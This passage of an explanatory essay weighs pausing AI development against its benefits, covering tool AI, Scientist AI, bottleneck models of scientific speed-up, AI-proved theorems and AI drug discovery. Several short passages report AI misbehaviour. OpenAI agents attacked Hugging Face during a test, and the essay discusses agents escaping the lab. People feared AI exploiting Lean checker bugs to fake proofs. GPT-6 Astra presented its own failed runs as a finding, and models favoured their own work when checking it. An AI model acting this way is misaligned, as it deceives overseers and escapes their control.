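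The openness addresses a second danger. The AI Futures Project argues that even if a company succeeded in aligning superintelligence, a few people would control it for some months and could use it to take over the world. Better alignment research would not prevent that. Amodei's evaluators might notice such a plan, but they would have no superintelligence of their own to resist it with.

### How long safety takes, and who can wait

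Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to take decades. Much depends on whether AI can do most of the safety research. In November 2025, before the acceleration that alarmed Amodei, Scher and colleagues argued that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hardest alignment problems, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. For that to succeed, researchers would need either AI that is already trustworthy or a way to get useful work from AI they don't trust. Faster progress makes AI more useful for safety research, but it also leaves less time to check the results.

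Whether one country can act alone depends largely on how long safety research would take. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries paused together but did not make others comply, they would have perhaps a couple of years. A six-month lead is long enough for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but not for the year or two that Amodei wants or for ten years of safety research.

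Amodei proposes lengthening the United States' lead over China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls. Lifland takes Amodei to mean that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly. The third step of the September essay's plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, so Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the order of steps. Amodei would start with domestic measures and seek an agreement with China as far as one is possible, while Lifland's main goal is the international deal.

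Amodei also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what a rival would do. He fears that an authoritarian state would take the lead and use it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no state would gain from the lead, because no one can control superintelligence and whoever builds it dies with everyone else. They think leaders who understood this would keep to a treaty out of fear for their own lives, and they would accept military force as a last resort against any who did not.

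This reply depends on leaders sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. The two concede that a government might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of gaining wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is much closer to that example than to certain death. A ban may still be justified at those odds, but rivals would have more reason to cheat, so the treaty would have to rely on inspection and punishment.

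A similar argument has arisen over whether a company should stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause lasting decades, but his *Against SURA* (2026) criticises people who want careful companies to stop whatever their competitors do. If no global pause comes, he wants those companies to be ahead, so that they can use their lead for last-minute safety research with very advanced AI. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a company would stop improving its models and move staff to alignment and product work, then resume if the others did not follow. Lifland's plan for the United States works in much the same way. Irving admits that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies are not used to doing.

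### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He gives no probabilities but calls the possibilities "many and quite plausible".

One risk of a pause is that it comes too early. People might then conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Bostrom prefers a late pause because developers could then test the real system. Advocates of stopping reply that no one can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so waiting for the ideal moment risks passing it. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments must control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. Both sides have a point, because the systems that would teach researchers the most about superintelligence are also the most dangerous to have.

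Work might also continue elsewhere, in secret or in countries that take fewer precautions. If the rules exempted national security, it could move to the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Scher and colleagues would therefore bind governments as well as companies, and let the United States and China verify each other's compliance. Bostrom agrees that an international ban with effective inspection might avoid militarisation, but warns that the apparatus needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair reply to supporters of an unregulated race, but less so to Amodei, who also wants regulation.

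A strictly enforced global ban would also make it easier for a temporary halt to become permanent. Development could not continue anywhere, and each generation of leaders might find reasons to put off the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. For people who want the medical benefits, this would be the worst failure on his list short of a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. These conditions give the halt a purpose but don't guarantee that it will end, because a few determined sceptics could prevent a consensus for a very long time. *AI 2040* sets a target date, which is firmer but could also slip.

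The danger of rapid catch-up is a strong objection to pauses that stop only large training runs. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In Lifland's estimate, continued research wins back nearly all of the time lost to Anthropic's six-week postponement, which shows the problem on a small scale. Yudkowsky and Soares would also stop AI research and the production of AI chips, which mostly answers the objection but makes their ban harder to agree on and enforce.

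Several other items on Bostrom's list are political. A campaign for a pause could produce rules that create paperwork without reducing risk, provoke AI companies into playing down the dangers, or discredit its supporters if no catastrophe follows. He allows that a campaign could also attract money to safety research.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

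## The case that the benefits do not require superintelligence

Slowing or stopping AI could leave people to die waiting for cures, but fewer would die if safer kinds of AI delivered some of those cures in the meantime. By Barnett's method, the break-even delay for a 10% risk of extinction is 13 years, assuming that nothing else saves the people who die while waiting. That delay would double to about 26 years if specialised or less autonomous AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, and rise to about 130 years if it could prevent nine-tenths of them.

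This argument is harder to make against Bostrom, whose go/no-go model assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. Suppose specialised AI cured enough diseases to raise average remaining life from 40 years to 60. In his model, launching superintelligence would still be worthwhile at any extinction risk below about 96%. That threshold would fall to about 50% only if AI short of superintelligence provided half of the extra years, which would require slowing ageing as well as curing diseases.

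### Aguirre's tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects) and high intelligence. He would let developers build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent general model that only answers questions and so lacks autonomy. He would hold back systems that match or exceed the best humans on all three, at least until scientists know how to control them and humanity as a whole has agreed to go ahead.

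Aguirre would enforce this partly with a hard limit on computing. A model could use at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, more than any AI system had used when he wrote in March 2025, and could run at no more than 10²⁰ operations a second. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties legally liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would face ordinary liability rules.

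Much scientific AI fits under the limit. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into the chatbot model GPT-4. He also expects hybrids, in which developers use half their permitted computing for general training and half for a single field. Regulators might have to keep lowering this limit as algorithms improve, as with the treaty limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

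Aguirre claims that tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", but he concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because almost everyone will still get the rewards if humanity waits until it can build more powerful AI safely. That is true of future generations, but people who die during the wait will miss those rewards, and how much AI helps them depends largely on how quickly the tools produce results.

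### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would keep AI general and highly intelligent but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to make anything happen. One component would generate theories and another would use them to answer questions.

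The system gives each theory a weight, which depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how briefly one can state it. Each extra bit (binary digit) needed to write a theory down halves its weight. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions:

probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability of the answer under that theory).

Suppose two theories fit the data on a new drug equally well. The simpler one puts the chance that a certain dose is toxic at 5%, and the other, which takes two more bits to state, puts it at 90%. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the system reports a risk of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%. A neural network trained in the usual way might settle on the simpler theory and confidently report 5%.

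A Scientist AI would also suggest the experiment most likely to show which theory is right. People would run the experiment and feed back the results, so research could continue without an AI that acts on its own. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next. Users could ask it about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, which would prevent it from making self-fulfilling forecasts.

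Bengio and colleagues would use the same system as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any action whose probability of harm was too high. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That condition will be hard to meet if companies keep spending most of their money on agents.

A user could also easily give a Scientist AI the autonomy that its designers left out, by asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Another user could simply ask it for help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that technical safeguards would need support from laws and treaties.

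No one yet knows whether the design can compete with the best current models. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading ones. Bengio founded LawZero to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million more, enough for a much larger test.

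### Protective technologies first

Both proposals apply an older principle called differential technological development, which Bostrom named in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall pace.

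Suppose companies that make synthetic DNA need three years to start screening every order for dangerous sequences, while an AI tool able to design viruses will be ready in one. The world would be exposed for two years. Holding back the tool for two years would close the gap, but so would starting the screening two years sooner, without delaying the tool's benefits. The principle therefore appeals to some people who oppose a general slowdown. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, among other things. Aguirre points to d/acc as a use for tool AI.

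The principle is hard to apply when one technology both protects and endangers people. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported changing a drug-design model's scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them, and an attacker would still have faced the difficulty of doing so. But the model was neither general nor autonomous, so narrowness alone does not make an AI system safe. Aguirre accepts this point and would regulate an expert virology system more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive.

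### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that superintelligence would transform the world as suddenly as its supporters and opponents expect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They do not consider it mundane, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts it on the scale of the industrial revolution.

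*AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventions change society only after people build products from them, adopt those products and reorganise their work. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI code editors, which individuals now use to make simple apps. Companies and regulators move slowly, so even a sudden advance in a laboratory would spread gradually. If this is right, superintelligence would add less to medicine in its first years than Bostrom's model assumes, and society would have more time to correct mistakes.

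Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), puts more weight on speeding things up. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise people who treat slow clinical trials as settling the matter, and ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could make drug testing faster. Such changes would let society get more out of the AI it already has.

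In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some harms could come quickly, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defences wherever an attack might come from. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay experts to find security flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids.

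Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale, but defenders used them too and made software safer. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Biology is a harder case because a company can often repair software within days, whereas a new vaccine has to go through the same slow trials as any other medicine, and an attacker can skip them.

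In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs, since unemployment was still below 5% and growth was average, but disagrees with them about danger. He worries that AI systems develop harmful abilities that their developers did not foresee.

This year's accidents support his concern. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses several, including the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption limits the damage from failures in ordinary use, but it protects much less against an agent that escapes from the laboratory.

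Narayanan himself says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Amodei believes such improvement has been speeding up progress since the summer. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace human researchers in that work, but weaker evidence against Amodei's claim, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions.

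### Can governments limit the most powerful systems?

Aguirre and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether limits on AI could work. Aguirre compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce and hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat a policy that relied on one chokepoint, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

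The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Controls on chips can make it harder to build AI far beyond today's best models, because that takes enormous amounts of computing power, but they do little to stop the spread of abilities that models already have. A government could therefore limit computing power to delay superintelligence and also invest in resilience against the AI that people can already use.

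Competition makes limits necessary if society wants to rely on tools. Bengio and colleagues expect rivalry between companies and between countries to favour AI that is more autonomous, and so more dangerous. A company saves more by replacing a scientist than by helping one, and a robotic laboratory that chooses its own next experiment can work overnight while a competitor waits for human approval. Aguirre's plan would need at least the United States and China to agree, so it faces many of the same political obstacles as a treaty to pause AI. Bengio and colleagues hope that agreement will be easier if countries can get many of the benefits safely, which seems reasonable, since each would give up less.

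### How much of the benefit can narrow systems deliver?

AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI can deliver these benefits. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, biologists around the world use its predictions, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But protein structure was an unusually suitable problem. Biologists had spent decades measuring structures that the system could learn from, and its developers could test its predictions against measured structures. A scientist looking for the cause of a poorly understood disease may have neither advantage.

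Bengio and colleagues say only that systems specialised in one science "might be sufficient (for now)". Where a problem needs broader knowledge, they suggest training a narrow system on the outputs of a powerful general one, a method called distillation. The narrow system could be safer to distribute, but someone would first have to build the general one safely.

Mathematics is the clearest case for general-purpose AI, because general-purpose models produced the breakthroughs of 2026. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. These results count against relying on narrow systems, but much less against relying on AI that only answers questions, because a proof is an answer, and a computer can check it without anyone having to trust the model that wrote it. No one knows whether a Scientist AI could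 have found the same proofs.

A fair comparison would give several research teams the same problem, budget and deadline. Some teams would use only specialised tools, some a general model that answers questions, and some autonomous agents. Judges would then count the drug candidates or materials that worked in the laboratory, without knowing which kind of AI each team had used. If the teams with a general model did much better than those with specialised tools, generality would be very valuable. If the teams with agents did better still, autonomy would be very valuable too. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment in many fields, because a field with as much data as protein science would favour specialised tools.

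The share of the benefits that narrow tools could deliver also depends on what slows research down. Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to reach patients, with 4 years of discovery and 8 of testing. Narrow tools that halved the discovery time would save 2 years, half as much as a superintelligence that made discovery instant. If the superintelligence could also halve the testing time through accurate simulation, it would save 8 years, and the tools' share would fall to a quarter.

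Researchers could start to measure that difference now by comparing how well specialised and general systems predict the results of clinical trials still under way. If the general systems were far better at identifying drugs that would fail, that would be strong evidence that much of the medical benefit requires more than narrow AI.

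## How far more intelligence can speed up science

Estimates of how much advanced AI would speed up science depend on how much of the work consists of slow steps, such as experiments and clinical trials, and on whether AI can shorten them. The best-known optimistic estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Amodei guessed that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

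### Amodei's estimate

The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei uses this term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct experiments through robots or human assistants. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

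Amodei's reasoning borrows from economics. More intelligence may do little for a science that is short of something else, just as more pilots do nothing for an air force that is short of planes. He lists five possible limits on progress. Physical processes take time, since cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and one experiment often has to wait for the results of another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions slow research down, as with clinical trials. And physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

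Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up in biology because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of its progress. He counts about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and believes that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few scientists often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

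These examples are suggestive, but Amodei chose them with hindsight. Successful scientists also attract more money and better students, and a discovery that now looks overdue may have needed some other tool first. His numbers are also consistent with a smaller effect. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. It would then make 50 years of progress in about 9 years and a century's worth in about 18. Making a century of progress in ten years would require the rest of biology to speed up too. Amodei thinks it mostly would, because new tools make other work easier.

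### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k. That share now takes f/k, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/k, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose half of a project's time is spent thinking and the other half waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast, because the experiments still take as long as before.

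| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI can make a project go ten times as fast only if it speeds up at least 90% of the work, no matter how intelligent the AI is. Few biology projects today have that much work that AI could speed up.

The formula gives the time for one project, but a field can run many at once. A project with five years of thinking and five of experiments would take five years if the thinking were instant. If AI also let the field run ten times as many such projects at once, it would finish twenty times as many each year, but each would still take at least five years. This explains how Amodei, in his essay, can be open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years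 in one.

Running projects in parallel would require the field in this example to do twenty times as much laboratory work each year, with the staff, equipment and animals to match. The projects must also be independent of one another, which Amodei believes is true of many major discoveries and perhaps most. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites models by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues in which AI helps scientists search for promising ideas. Better predictions speed up discovery in these models, but scientists still need the capacity to test those predictions.

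### Bottlenecks in models of economic growth

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. William Baumol observed that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this idea that Jones built with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones.

In the model, producing anything requires many tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't, because every task is necessary in a fixed amount. If machines become so plentiful that the automated tasks are no longer a constraint, output per worker rises by a factor of

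(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)).

With half the tasks automated, output doubles if σ = 0, as in the bottleneck formula, and quadruples if σ = ½. With 90% automated, output rises 10 times if σ = 0 and 100 times if σ = ½. So if scientists can use more thinking to get by with fewer experiments, bottlenecks matter much less. Jones and Christopher Tonetti are trying to measure how much past automation contributed to growth, but Jones notes that this is harder for research, because it requires measuring the output of ideas.

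Jones applies the same model to research itself. If AI steadily takes over more research tasks but never all of them, technology eventually grows at a constant rate:

growth rate = (growth in the number of scientists + boost from automation) / (1 − φ).

The boost equals θ/(1 − σ), where θ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The number φ is positive if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier and negative if it makes them harder. Suppose θ is 1%, σ is ½, φ is −1, and the number of scientists grows by 1% a year. The boost is then 2%, and technology grows by (1% + 2%)/2 = 1.5% a year. If AI raised θ to 5%, the boost would be 10% and technology would grow by 5.5% a year. Growth at that rate would transform living standards within a generation, but it would not be an explosion.

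The result changes if machines do every research task. More technology then produces more machines, which produce more technology, and a shortage of scientists no longer slows the process. If the stock of machines grows in proportion to technology, the growth rate is proportional to technology raised to the power φ. When φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one come faster, and growth in the model accelerates without limit, though physical limits would eventually stop it in practice.

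Ruan reports that Jones, in 2026, contrasted a future of explosive growth with one limited by bottlenecks, and that Davidson found the conditions for explosive growth from automated AI research hard to meet. In Jones's model, the outcome depends on whether some part of research still needs people or anything else that AI can't multiply. Even if that part is small, it could hold back long-run growth while still allowing an enormous one-off gain.

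Electrification, computers and the internet did not lastingly speed up economic growth in the United States, which is a reason for caution about AI. Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the latest of them. But none of the earlier inventions could do research by itself, so they are a weak guide to AI that can. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

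### Redesigning the slow steps

Both the bottleneck formula and the simplest growth models treat the slow steps as fixed. Amodei argues that AI can also change them. It might help researchers use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or persuade governments to simplify their rules. He expects bottlenecks to hold AI back a great deal at first and less over time.

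A project might need ten rounds of experiments on cells. In each round the cells grow for a week, and scientists then spend a week analysing the results and preparing the next round, so the project takes 20 weeks. If AI and robots did the scientists' part instantly, it would take 10 weeks. If AI also chose such informative experiments that five rounds were enough, it would take 5 weeks. If a simulation replaced all but one final check, it would take one week, even though the cells grew no faster.

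The last step is the hardest, because scientists can trust a simulation only after comparing it with real experiments. They can do this quickly where experiments take days. For ageing, the comparison could take decades, unless they can use records and samples from people already studied for that long. Redesign can therefore remove much of the waiting in some fields but almost none of it in others, at least for the first generation of researchers to use advanced AI.

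### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments, so AI could in principle speed up nearly all of their work. The bottleneck formula therefore implies that mathematics should be among the first fields to accelerate, which is what happened in 2026.

In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. In October, it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians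 estimate how often prime numbers occur. That same autumn, AI also solved problems that had been open for decades in theoretical computer science, which, like mathematics, needs no laboratory.

Checking such proofs could easily have become the new bottleneck. Alpöge's was 17 million lines long, probably more than people had ever written in Lean, the programming language he used. But a computer can check a Lean proof step by step. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) logged in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts had compiled without errors and that one independent checking program had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement.

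This speed was possible because people had already redesigned the slow step. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's checking programs, and some users worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also built a checker with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had only just finished it when the community needed it for the Riemann hypothesis.

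Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and hoped that a proof would give them new methods for other problems. Williams reports that it is too early to tell whether this one will. AI has clearly sped up theorem proving, but no one has yet shown an equal gain in human understanding or practical uses.

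Williams also says this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Those fields don't need experiments, and unlike in most sciences, a computer can check an AI model's answer almost immediately.

### Research agents and automated laboratories

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested how well models do its own research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which models did tasks such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results on the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

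An AI that scores 65% saves less time than one might expect, because people have to check and repair its work. For example, when GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who missed the error might have based months of work on it. If checking and repairing an AI's work takes a third of the time the task used to take, the AI can at most triple a researcher's speed, even if it does the work instantly.

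*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so it is risky to let them check their own work.

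Epoch is a single organisation whose research needs computers rather than laboratories, so the test can't measure progress in biology or chemistry. It does show that models able to prove famous theorems still make poor judgements in ordinary research. Kapoor and colleagues' test supports this, since its expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. But the low scores may soon rise. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.

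Other researchers have tested AI agents' designs in real experiments. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had one language model act as the head of a laboratory and others as its specialists, while a human researcher gave general guidance. The agents chose protein-design software and used it to propose 92 nanobodies, small antibody fragments meant to bind to the virus that causes Covid-19. People then made and tested the nanobodies, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus.

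OpenAI came closer to a fully automated laboratory in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). It connected its model GPT-5 to robotic equipment at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed a batch of experiments, received the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%.

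These are real results, but neither study gave a human team the same task and equipment, so they don't show how much time AI saved. Both also had a quick, clear measure of success, either how strongly a molecule binds or how much a protein costs. An automated laboratory can try thousands of mixtures at once, which is the kind of parallel work Amodei relies on. It helps much less when a single result takes a year, or when scientists don't yet know what to measure.

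### How past forecasts have fared

Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

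Todd acknowledges that his own forecast was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium prizes until about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

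This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will be unable to do some intellectual task for decades. It is much weaker evidence about how fast laboratory science will go. In the bottleneck formula, better AI mainly raises k, the speed-up in the steps AI can do. If those steps are half the work, raising k from 10 to 100 only increases the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 2.0. A forecaster who is badly wrong about AI's abilities could therefore be nearly right about the pace of a field that depends on slow experiments.

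One prediction Todd reviews fits this pattern. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, so wider effects may just be late. Forecasters who underestimate AI may also underestimate how many steps it can take over or redesign, which would make their estimates of f too low as well as those of k.

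Amodei's own prediction is harder to judge. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Today's models fit his description of it in mathematics, but not in the everyday research that Epoch tested. If the 5 to 10 years in his prediction have not yet begun, the lack of a biological revolution so far is not evidence against it.

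## What AI has done for drug discovery and medicine

Drug development combines intellectual work, which AI can speed up, with tests in people, which take months or years. AI has already shortened the early stages, and a few of the resulting drugs have done well in trials. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

### From target to approval

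A new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then adjust it until it is potent, safe and easy for the body to absorb. The company tests it in cells and animals, then in people in three phases, before asking a regulator to approve it.

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Estimates of that size include the money companies lose on drugs that fail. The usual discovery time given below comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, and the trial figures are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

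| Stage | Main question | Usual time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Which target, and which molecule? | 3 to 5 years | No standard figure |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

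Multiplying the shares shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases, or one in 16.

AI can help at each stage of drug development. To choose a target, it can search data on genes and diseased tissue for a protein that nobody has linked to the disease. Chemists then need to know the target's shape, because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on it. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which can take months or years to measure in a laboratory. The newer AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. Other models propose new molecules or estimate how the body will handle them. In trials, AI can help predict which patients will respond and whether a trial is likely to succeed.

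Researchers can know a protein's shape without knowing whether blocking that protein will make a patient better. Many drugs fail in phase 2 trials because they do too little against the disease, and even a molecule that fits its target perfectly will fail if the target is wrong.

### How much time faster discovery saves

Suppose, as before, that a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, including 4 years of discovery. Of the other 8 years, safety tests in cells and animals take 1, the three phases of trials take 6, and the application and review take 1. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a molecule for its lung drug rentosertib. The bottleneck formula shows how much difference that would make to the whole schedule:

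| What AI speeds up | Time to approval | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | None |
| Discovery takes 18 months | 9.5 years | 1.3 times |
| Discovery is instant | 8 years | 1.5 times |
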